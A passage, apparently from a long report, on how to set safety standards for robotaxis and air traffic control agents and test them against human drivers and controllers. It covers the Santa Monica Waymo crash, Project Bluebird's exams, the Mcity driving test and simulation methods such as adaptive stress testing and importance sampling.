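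An attentive driver is therefore a better minimum standard, although attentive drivers are hard to find in the data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that analysts cannot solve this just by removing phone use from the records, because earlier research found that drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting.

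A regulator could also use a professional as the comparison. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, according to *Automated vehicles*. This standard is more demanding than the British draft and easier to test, because assessors can record how such people drive. In air traffic control and prescribing, only licensed professionals do the job, so they are the natural comparison. Even there, the benefit depends on what would otherwise have happened. Software that is slightly worse than a doctor could still help a patient who cannot get an appointment and might otherwise go without the medicine.

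Whoever sets the standard can use both comparisons. The people the system actually replaces are the right comparison for estimating its benefit, and a careful, competent operator is the right comparison for setting the minimum level of safety. The two aims of the British Act roughly match these two uses.

### When one group's risk rises

Suppose robotaxis replace all the cars in a city and serious injuries fall from 100 to 60 a year. Injuries to cyclists rise from 10 to 20, while injuries to everyone else fall from 90 to 40.

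| Standard | Is it met? |
|---|---|
| Less total harm than human drivers cause | Yes, harm is down 40% |
| No increase in any group's risk | No, if cyclists ride as much as before |
| No disproportionate increase in any group's risk, as in the British draft | Probably not, since cyclists' injuries double while others' more than halve |
| Behaviour of a careful and competent driver | Not if the extra injuries come from mistakes that such a driver would avoid |
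| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Not if an affordable change would protect the cyclists |

Before rejecting the robotaxis, an assessor should find out whether the risk per mile cycled has changed. If people cycle twice as much because the streets feel safer, 20 injuries represent the same risk as 10 did. The increase could also be due to chance, because even if cycling and risk both stayed the same, 30 injuries would split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about one time in ten.

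If the increase is real, someone who cycles everywhere bears the extra risk without being asked for their consent, and gets little of the benefit. Defenders of the robotaxis can argue that a person who did not know whether they would be a cyclist or a passenger would choose the city with 60 injuries, but people do know which they are. The draft British principle is a reasonable compromise, although it leaves the regulator to decide how large an increase is "disproportionate".

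The developer may not have to choose between 100 injuries and 60. If slowing the cars near cyclists brought cyclists' injuries back to 10 without affecting anyone else, the total would be 50. It is harder to decide what to do while the developer works on the change.

### Better on average and the cost of delay

Koopman accepts that robotaxis should cause less harm than human drivers but regards this as only a starting point. A system that causes less harm on average can still be unacceptable, for example if it shifts risk onto vulnerable people.

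Negligence also matters. A human driver owes other road users a duty of care, and a good record does not excuse a breach of it. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman asked the US Congress to give a computer driver the same duty as a human in the same situation, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. Koopman's example of negligent driving is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A robotaxi from the company Cruise accelerated towards a crossing while a pedestrian was still on it. Another car then struck the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi later moved with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

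Koopman also objects to leaving known defects in place because a system's average safety record is good. Regulators order recalls for specific dangers, such as rolling through stop signs, whatever the car's overall record. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 of the cars in November 2026. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions in its recall filing, but a good average record does not excuse repeatedly passing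 stopped school buses.

The main reply is that people also die while the replacement is delayed. Human drivers are involved in crashes that kill nearly 40,000 people a year in the United States, and *Automated vehicles* argues along these lines against setting the British standard above careful and competent driving. A stricter standard would probably delay the vehicles and any safety benefit they bring.

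In the cyclist example, the robotaxis prevent a net 40 injuries a year. A six-month delay to fix the problem would allow 20 more injuries in total, whereas an immediate release would injure five more cyclists. These figures assume that robotaxis take over all of the city's driving on the first day. If they start with 1% of it, the same delay would allow 0.2 more injuries, unless it also holds up the later expansion. A company can often fix a defect while its fleet is small, or keep its cars away from the streets where the defect matters.

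The reply also assumes that the robotaxis are safer, which a new developer has yet to show. Once there is good evidence that they are, a regulator who delays them by demanding perfection will be responsible for some avoidable deaths. This is a reason to accept imperfect systems, but hardly a reason to leave a known, fixable fault alone. In an exchange with a reader, Koopman concedes that judging robotaxis incident by incident may not minimise total harm, but predicts that society will insist on judging them that way.

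### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the street between it and a large SUV. She had minor injuries. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

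According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph in its peer-reviewed model, and presented the difference as a safety benefit.

Waymo did not name the model, but it was probably NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, which Scanlon and colleagues developed at the company. NIEON models how a driver avoids a collision once a conflict has begun. It does not model how drivers avoid the conflict itself, for instance by slowing down where parked cars block the view. In each simulation, the modelled human starts with the speed and position that the Waymo car had chosen, then reacts and brakes or steers as an attentive person would. This is a fair way to isolate emergency reactions. In 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal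 crashes, the Waymo software prevented 12 collisions and the modelled human prevented 10.

If Waymo used NIEON for Santa Monica, the modelled human also arrived at 17 mph, so the result cannot show whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly. Koopman makes this criticism in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* and argues that a child appearing between cars at drop-off time is an ordinary event that drivers should expect. Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

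A rough calculation shows how much the earlier speed matters. With the same braking force, a given braking distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Waymo's modelled human slowed from 17 to 14 mph, a reduction of 17² − 14² = 93. Over the same distance, a driver who had arrived at 10 mph would have slowed to

√(10² − 93) ≈ 2.6 mph

The slower driver would also have travelled about 3 metres less during a one-second reaction time, leaving enough room to brake to a stop. But a driver going at the permitted 25 mph would have hit the girl at more than 23 mph. The comparison can therefore favour either the human or the autonomous system, depending on the human's speed.

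It is uncertain whether a careful driver would have slowed to 10 mph. Seventeen miles per hour was well below the limit, but other children were nearby, a crossing guard was on duty, and the car had just dropped someone off at the school. These are strong reasons to expect a child to step out, and they make Koopman's criticism more convincing than Waymo's defence. Investigators could get better evidence by asking driving examiners to drive down the same street at drop-off time and recording their speeds.

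NHTSA is investigating the same issue. According to its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it set out to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. It later asked how Waymo's cars identify school zones, choose their speed there and recognise groups of children. Waymo replied, but the public copy of its reply omits the answers. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings on 3 March 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since.

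In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver, which it says can also represent how a competent driver anticipates danger and stays out of a conflict. Such a model could in principle be used to study the Santa Monica approach, but none of the published tests involved a pedestrian. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with human data in three situations: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the lane and a car failing to give way at a junction.

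The model reproduces human limitations as well as human skill. In one version of the oncoming-car test, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many possible manoeuvres, it crashed in 52%. A regulator who adopts such a model as the standard must therefore decide how capable the modelled driver should be, because a robotaxi that crashed in 70% of these runs would pass against the original model but fail against the more capable one.

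## Examining the system as a human candidate is examined

Once a regulator has set the standard, an assessor can examine the system against it. Air traffic control, driving and medicine already have examinations that people must pass before they may do the work. An assessor can adapt one of these instead of inventing a test, and experts in the profession, not the system's developer, have chosen its requirements. But these experts designed the examinations for human candidates, so some parts do not apply to a machine, and some things that a machine must demonstrate are missing.

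### From a syllabus to an exam for machines

Project Bluebird's Machine Basic Training adapts the first course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. As Carvell and colleagues describe it, the human course lasts five months. Trainees study subjects such as law, weather and aircraft performance, and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in Medway, a fictional block of airspace. A member of staff plays the pilots. Instructors grade six competencies:

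- Safety means keeping aircraft the required distance apart with fail-safe instructions.
- Controlling means giving effective instructions to turn, climb and descend.
- Planning means anticipating how the traffic will develop.
- Coordination means agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary, and keeping to the agreement.
- Communication means using the radio clearly and in the standard wording.
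- Human factors include a trainee's attitude to training and resilience after mistakes.

The team began by tracing the legal requirements to things an examiner can observe. British regulations set out what trainee controllers must learn, the Civil Aviation Authority groups these requirements by type of controller, and an internal NATS document records how instructors teach and assess each one. Practical exercises assess 39 of the objectives in that document. The team left out the others, such as aviation law, which are covered by written and oral exams.

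An objective such as "Identify separation problems" is still too vague to grade. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped the team turn the objectives into more specific behaviours, many taken from an international manual on assessing controllers. For example, the agent has to monitor whether its instructions are working, adjust them when necessary and correct its own errors. An examiner can watch for each of these, and a regulator can trace a failure back to a legal requirement.

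The team also had to declare that the exam would not cover human factors or nearly all of communication. The agents send typed instructions through a software interface. They did not have to negotiate with a neighbouring sector to resolve conflicts, because the simulator fixed those agreements in advance. The developers could switch off the simulated wind if an agent could not cope with it.

Leaving a task out of the exam can make the remaining tasks easier. A controller can speak to only one pilot at a time, but the simulator lets an agent instruct several aircraft at once. If each instruction and reply takes 10 seconds, six of them take a minute, in which an airliner flying at 450 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles, more than the minimum horizontal distance required between aircraft. An agent whose plan needs six instructions sent at once could therefore do well in the exam and fail over a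 real radio.

Carvell and colleagues wanted to keep the scope broad but remove objectives that complicated the engineering and were not part of the core task. That is reasonable for research, but if someone used the exam to support replacing a controller, every excluded duty would need its own test.

### Setting and marking the exam

Developers could run the 30 or so training exercises as often as they liked, but the team kept the exam exercises hidden, as the college does with its trainees. Secrecy matters even more with a machine, because a developer can run an agent through the same exercise thousands of times and adjust it until it passes, while a trainee who has seen the questions might memorise a few answers. Resits weaken the secrecy, because the examiners' reports describe what went wrong. A new set of exercises for each attempt would stop developers from correcting only the faults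 that the last set exposed.

Each agent controls traffic in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watches. The team tells the instructors beforehand what is out of scope, so that they do not mark an agent down for skipping it. For each exercise, the instructor writes a report and grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.

A certified assessor then reads all the reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may. To pass the exam, a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency, so excellent planning cannot make up for poor safety.

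Expert judgement is useful only if different experts reach similar judgements. Carvell and colleagues tested this with 19 recorded exercises, some controlled by human trainees and others by agents. At least seven instructors graded each one independently. Spearman's rho, which compares how two instructors rank the same performances, averaged 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Kendall's W, which compares all the instructors at once on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was clearly lower when the team repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, so chance does not explain the result. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

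These figures show real but moderate agreement, and one examiner's opinion of a borderline candidate could easily be wrong. Averaging several opinions helps. If examiners' errors are independent and the agreement between two of them is *r*, a standard formula for the reliability of the average of *k* examiners' scores is

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If a single examiner's reliability is *r* = 0.59, the average score of three examiners watching the same exercise would have a reliability of about 0.81, assuming their errors are independent. The errors are probably not fully independent, because the examiners are all instructors at the same college. If they shared a wrong idea of how a machine fails, they would agree and still be mistaken.

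The simulator must also reproduce the exercises accurately, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team checks this. NATS (2026) reports that it used a platform developed from the same technology to assess human applicants in autumn 2025.

### How Hawk and Falcon did

Two prototype agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows experts' rules. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten their routes and let them reach their cruising level sooner. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and levels, and repeatedly adjusts these to find a safe and efficient plan for all the traffic. The developers revised Hawk's rules and entered it again in August.

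| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The January grades partly reflect how the developers built the agents. Falcon can only choose plans in which aircraft leave the sector as agreed, and its coordination was perfect. But its instructions looked less like the orderly, repeatable technique the college teaches. Hawk got higher marks for controlling in the individual exercises because its rules came from people who use that technique, but the marks were still too low to pass.

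The examiners' reports explain why Hawk failed on coordination. Three aircraft missed their agreed exit levels. One was so high that it affected two sectors above, and Hawk had not tried to make it circle to lose height. On planning, the examiners wrote that Hawk's short-term plans did not always take the wider traffic into account. The developers could see from these comments what to change, whereas a grade alone would have shown only that Hawk planned badly. They changed the rules so that Hawk would identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In August every aircraft left at its agreed level, and the examiners noted the earlier planning.

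An agent can fail for reasons outside its method. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon concludes that the design was sound and that the problem was processing power. Even if that is the right diagnosis for the developers, an assessor should still record a failure, because the exam tests the software on the hardware that will run it, and the two together must keep up with live traffic.

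### Separation kept but not ensured

Neither agent let two aircraft come too close in the performances covered by the published safety comments. The assessor wrote that Falcon had "no losses of separation in any of the exercises" but had not ensured safety in several situations. Hawk also maintained separation throughout, but the assessor counted one unsafe instruction and "six examples of failures to ensure separation".

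A controller ensures separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if something unexpected happens and no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 30,000 feet. A second is 40 nautical miles away, flying towards it and about to climb from 28,000 feet. They approach each other at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they will be 5 nautical miles apart after 2 minutes and 20 seconds. If the second aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be at about 32,700 feet by then, safely above the first. If it is heavy and manages only 1,000 feet a minute, it will be only about 300 feet above the first, and the required separation is 1,000 feet. A careful controller lets it climb only to 29,000 feet until the two have passed, which keeps them safely apart whatever the rate of climb, even if the radio fails.

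An exam that counted only losses of separation would usually miss this fault. Hawk failed six times in 90 minutes of exercises, or four times an hour. If, as an invented figure, 1% of such failures led to a loss of separation because a pilot responded late or the wind changed, an agent that failed six times would have a 94% chance (0.99⁶) of finishing the exam without a loss. At the same failure rate in real traffic, it would lose separation about once every 25 hours. Exercises contain more conflicts than ordinary traffic, but the examiners were right to grade the method as well as the outcome.

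There is good reason to hold a machine to the rule on fail-safe instructions at least as strictly as a trainee. A developer could object that the rule compensates for a human weakness, because a controller who is busy elsewhere may not look back at an aircraft for a minute, whereas a computer can check every aircraft each second and correct its plan. But constant checking does not help if the pilot cannot hear the correction or the computer stops working. Someone else would then have to take over, and would need aircraft whose last instructions were still safe.

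### A driving test for software

Henry Liu's team at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, has developed a driving exam called the Behavioral Competency Test. Like a human driving test, it checks basic skills in ordinary and dangerous situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, in which the examiner needs no access to the software and judges it only by how the car behaves.

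The exam covers 14 competencies, each with its own scenario. The team turns a scenario into individual cases by changing a few numbers. When another car cuts in, for example, these are its distance ahead and how much slower it is. The difficulty of a case depends on how hard the car under test must brake to avoid a collision. If the other car then keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration, ignoring reaction time, is approximately

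(difference in speed)² ÷ (2 × distance)

If the other car is 4 metres per second slower and cuts in 10 metres ahead, the required deceleration is 0.8 m/s², which is gentle braking. At 3 metres it is 2.7 m/s², and at 1.5 metres it is 5.3 m/s².

The team compared these values with the braking of human drivers in 11,701 recorded cut-ins to decide what counts as difficult. A case is low-risk if it requires braking at 0.27 to 1.96 m/s², medium-risk up to 4.41 m/s² and high-risk up to 7.06 m/s², which is about the most that tyres can achieve on a dry road. About one driver in 100 braked harder than 4.41 m/s². The exam leaves out cases that need almost no reaction and cases in which no car could stop in time. For some other scenarios, the team used a different measure, such as the time available to change lanes.

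Nobody can test every combination of distance and speed, so the team assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. A pass on a harder case covers a smaller range of similar cases, so the exam has more cases where the driving is difficult. The team chose enough cases to claim 95% confidence in each competency that a car passes, but this confidence depends on that assumption. A human who brakes in time for a car 10 metres ahead will also do so at 11 metres, but software may have a fault that appears only at one particular distance. The team's companion Driving Intelligence Test, which uses continuous simulated traffic, found such a fault at a roundabout.

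In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave the exam to Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that researchers often use. They ran each of the 783 cases three times in simulation. The software failed a competency if it had a collision in any run, and it failed the exam if it failed any competency.

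| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Follow the car ahead | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a car drifting in from the next lane | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to an oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a car turning left across the road | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
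| Respond to a car turning right into the road | 72 | 3% | Fail |
| Turn right | 37 | 32% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Enter a roundabout | 40 | 7% | Fail |
| Respond to a car entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Pass a stopped car that partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
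| Respond to a traffic light turning yellow | 40 | 0% | Pass |

Autoware passed six of the 14. It crashed in 7 of 273 runs when turning left across oncoming traffic. A benchmark would have recorded a 97% success rate, but a learner who hit another car on one left turn in 39 would not get a licence, so the strict rule makes sense. The result is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may perform better than Autoware.

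The exam also grades how much room the car leaves when it avoids a crash. In about half the runs with a car drifting in from the next lane, Autoware passed the test but its driving counted as aggressive. Small margins matter because, as Part I explains, other road users lose confidence and may hesitate when a car brakes late for a pedestrian. Excessive caution is also dangerous because a driver behind may not expect such early or hard braking. Autoware overreacted in most of the cut-in runs. At crosswalks, it usually waited at least two seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path, but in six of 150 runs it moved off less than a second afterwards.

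An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), called the exam the Driver Licensing Test. Autoware passed six of 14 scenarios in both versions, but not the same six. In the earlier version, it failed when cars cut in or drifted in from the next lane, and passed when turning left across traffic and entering a roundabout. All four results were reversed in the later version, which a regulator who saw only the totals would miss. The team had changed the number of cases in three of these scenarios, which may account for part of the difference.

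The earlier study also describes individual crashes. In one, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead, which left enough room for a gentle stop, but Autoware braked only when the pedestrian was very close. In another, a car turned left in front of Autoware, which began braking within a second but never harder than 3 m/s², although avoiding the crash required more than 4.3 m/s². Autoware either detected the pedestrian too late or waited too long to brake in the first case, and braked promptly but not hard enough in the second. The totals count both cases as collisions, but a developer would look for the causes in different parts of the software.

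The team also tried the exam on a test track with a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a system whose users had to be ready to intervene. Low robotic platforms moved a dummy car and a dummy child into the Tesla's path. In five cases the dummy car turned left in front of the Tesla, and in the other five the child crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The Tesla stopped in time in all ten. The trial showed that an outside examiner can test a commercial car without the manufacturer's help, but it was too small to certify the car. A system that crashed in one in five such cases would still have about an 11% chance of passing all ten.

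### What a human examination takes for granted

A human driving test is short because the examiner can assume a lot about the candidate. In the University of Michigan paper *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle write that most licensing tests check vision, knowledge of the rules, and the skill to control the car. They argue that self-driving cars should have to pass a licensing test too, partly because their sensors and software differ between manufacturers.

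But even these three checks rely on the candidate being human. If a person can read a sign from the required distance, the examiner does not check whether they can also recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, but a machine might read every sign and fail to recognise the child. The simulated exam at Mcity tested Autoware's decisions but not its perception, because Liu and colleagues gave it the exact position of every road user. The Tesla on the track had to use its own cameras.

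A similar point applies to knowledge of the rules. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), Koopman imagines a lorry that has broken down on a two-lane road. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round it, even though this means crossing a double yellow line. Examiners don't need to test this, because people understand what the line is for. A machine that only follows the rule might wait behind the lorry for hours, while one that has learned to ignore the line might cross it on a blind bend.

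Examiners can also rely on a human candidate's self-preservation. A person driving into thick fog slows down, whether or not the test covered fog, because they do not want to be hurt. A car's software has no such fear, so it slows down only if its developers wrote a rule for fog or its training happened to produce the same behaviour.

Koopman argues mainly from the minimum driving age, which is about 16 in most American states, and regards it as a rough substitute for testing maturity. A gifted 12-year-old could pass a driving test, but no state would give the child a licence. People of about 16 can usually tell when something is wrong, become more careful when they are unsure, and improvise when something strange happens. Nobody has an equivalent test for a machine, and Koopman considers machine learning especially bad at recognising unfamiliar situations.

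Human examinations also have the advantage of a track record. Licensing authorities can look at how earlier candidates drove after passing, and change the test if too many crashed. There are no earlier candidates to look at when the first machine passes. Passing a bad candidate by mistake would also matter more with a machine, because every car that runs the software has the same faults, while a bad human driver is only one dangerous person on the road.

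### Why the exam is still worth setting

Koopman would keep the road test, because a car that cannot pass one clearly has a problem and an exam is an easy way to find out. Liu expects a company that is ready for large-scale operation to pass a basic test easily, but acknowledges that no test could prevent every crash, according to Fortune (2024). SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies* (2021) describes such assessments as a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further work. Hardly anyone in this debate believes that a pass is sufficient, and the disagreement is over what else to require. Koopman would require evidence of careful engineering, which would serve the purpose that age serves for a human driver.

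A machine may also fail a human exam for reasons that have little to do with safety, so passing should not automatically be treated as necessary. Examiners used to one technique might mark down an unfamiliar method that works just as well, and Falcon lost marks for controlling because of its unusual routes. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, plan to have instructors judge another Bluebird agent partly on how human-like its solutions are. This is relevant to safety because pilots and neighbouring controllers cope better with instructions they expect. But an assessor should be able to name the danger each requirement guards against, and drop requirements that only reflect habit.

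Examiners who know the job can also notice problems that nobody thought to score. The journalists Karp and Iannotta report that in earlier Bluebird trials on recorded traffic, human controllers commenting on an agent's work pointed out faults in the simulation, such as a sector with the wrong shape. Automatic scoring would have counted the agent's results in that sector as valid.

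## Searching for failures in simulation

An exam covers only the situations its examiners thought of, so assessors also have to look for dangerous situations that nobody anticipated and estimate how often the system would fail in them. They do much of this search in simulation, because a simulated crash hurts nobody and a computer can replay it exactly.

### Why random driving finds little

The simplest method is to let the system drive in realistic simulated traffic and count the crashes. When crashes are rare, the uncertainty of the result depends on how many occur:

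relative standard error ≈ 1 ÷ √(number of crashes)

Estimating a car's crash rate with a standard error of 10% takes 100 crashes. A car that crashes three times per million miles, about the human rate in Michigan, needs about 33 million miles to crash that often. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 150 years of driving, and 1,000 computers simulating it in real time would need eight weeks. A car that is ten times as safe needs ten times as many miles, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the probability of failure, as Arief, Huang and colleagues explain in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020). Changing the car may mean starting the test again, according to Feng, Yan and colleagues in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021).

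In almost all simulated miles, nothing dangerous happens, so some methods concentrate computing time on dangerous moments. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides the goals of these methods into finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A developer who wants to fix faults may need only the failures, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the system on the road also needs to know how often they would happen.

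### Scenario catalogues

A scenario catalogue is a list of situations with adjustable parameters, such as the 14 scenarios of the Mcity driving exam. Its main advantages are that anyone can repeat the tests, use them to compare two systems, and see what the tests cover.

Liu and colleagues chose the Mcity scenarios to represent every type of collision between vehicles in local crash records, as well as collisions with pedestrians. These types made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. The scenarios leave out the rest, which would include crashes in which a single car runs off the road.

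A catalogue based on crash records also reflects the mistakes of human drivers. Arief and colleagues point out this weakness in existing test programmes. People rarely brake hard for a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus, so an engineer relying on crash records would have little reason to test for it.

The number of cases also grows quickly as scenarios become more detailed. With ten values to try for each number, a scenario described by two numbers takes 100 cases, while a busy junction described by ten numbers would take 10 billion.

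### Optimising for the worst case

An optimisation program uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. Suppose a car cuts in 10 metres ahead and the system stops with 4 metres to spare. The program tries 8 metres, which leaves 2 metres to spare, and then makes the other car brake as well. It keeps changing the numbers in whichever direction brings the cars closer, until they collide or it runs out of time.

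A search program that uses earlier results to choose the next simulation can find a failure in far fewer runs than testing a grid of cases, and the tester needs no access to the system's code. If each simulation is slow, the program can fit a fast statistical model to the results so far to predict where failures are likely. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of this kind, developed with aircraft certification in mind.

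The worst case found in simulation may not be worth knowing about if nothing could have prevented it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, too late for any driver to avoid a crash. A program that looks only for collisions will still report it. Searches also tend to settle on one failure and leave others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Starting the search from many different situations helps, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

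### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues' method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely path to a failure. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. ACAS X warns pilots who are on a collision course and advises them, for example, to climb or descend. It does not replace pilots, but the same method works for a system that acts by itself.

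In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the surroundings of the system under test. In the ACAS X simulations, it chose how the pilots manoeuvred when they were not following the system's advice. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The algorithm learned from a score with three parts:

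- If the run ended in a near collision, it received a fixed reward.
- If the run ended without one, it received a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft, so that it could tell a close miss from a distant one.
- At every step before the end, it received the logarithm of the probability of the manoeuvre it had chosen, which made unlikely manoeuvres expensive.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Two manoeuvres that each have a probability of 0.1 together lower the score by as much as one with a probability of 0.01, so the total score reflects how likely the whole sequence is. Among the paths that end in a near collision, the most likely one gets the highest score.

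The team had ACAS X only as a finished program whose internal state they could not see. The algorithm therefore controlled the simulator's random numbers, and could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same numbers from the start. It then tried different continuations, exploring the promising ones more often.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18. They found none using random simulation with the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to the system's advice. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and the system reversed its advice too late.

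With three aircraft, the team found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In several of these, all three aircraft received contradictory messages about which should climb. The system then gave them all the same climb rate, so they came closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The team began with aircraft that were likely to come close, and the algorithm then steered them together, so the 18% is not the risk of a near collision in an ordinary encounter. In the other 82 encounters, nobody can tell whether a near collision was impossible or the algorithm missed it. What counts as "most likely" depends on the model of the pilots. Lee and colleagues think some sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model assumed, because it left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

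The method can also compare two systems. The team looked for near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the system it was to replace. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 28, and the reverse search found 39 that happened only with TCAS. Some of the 28 arose because ACAS X waits longer before issuing advice, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% in large sets of simulated encounters, so the average alone would not have revealed these new weaknesses. A robotaxi company could run the same comparison before each software update.

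### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the result. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a situation *x* in realistic traffic, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation. After *n* runs with situations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ drawn from the altered simulation, the estimate is

crash probability ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ crash(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ *q*(*x*ᵢ)

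Here crash(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio *P* ÷ *q* is the run's weight. If the altered simulation produces a situation 1,000 times too often, each crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash, so the extra frequency and the reduced weight cancel out on average.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 10,000, and the system crashes in 20% of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash probability is then 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002 per trip, or one crash in 50,000 trips. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 trips would contain about one close cut-in and probably no crash.

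In the altered simulation, a close cut-in happens on half of all trips. Ten thousand trips then contain about 5,000 cut-ins and 1,000 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

1,000 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00002

This is the right answer, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need about 56 million trips to be as precise.

When a run contains several altered moves, its weight is the product of their ratios. If the tester makes a move 100 times as likely and a simulated driver makes that move twice, the run's weight is 1/10,000. If the tester altered every vehicle at every moment, each weight would be the product of so many ratios that a few runs could dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues avoid this by altering at most one vehicle at a time, and only when it could soon cause a crash. In their motorway simulations, they changed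 less than 2% of the moves made by nearby vehicles.

Importance sampling helps most when the system is already safe. In a test of two simple driving programs, each run covered 400 metres. For one program, importance sampling needed 87,400 runs to reach a precision that took ordinary simulation 43.9 million. For the other, safer program, it needed 23,200 runs instead of 141 million.

### When a precise estimate is wrong

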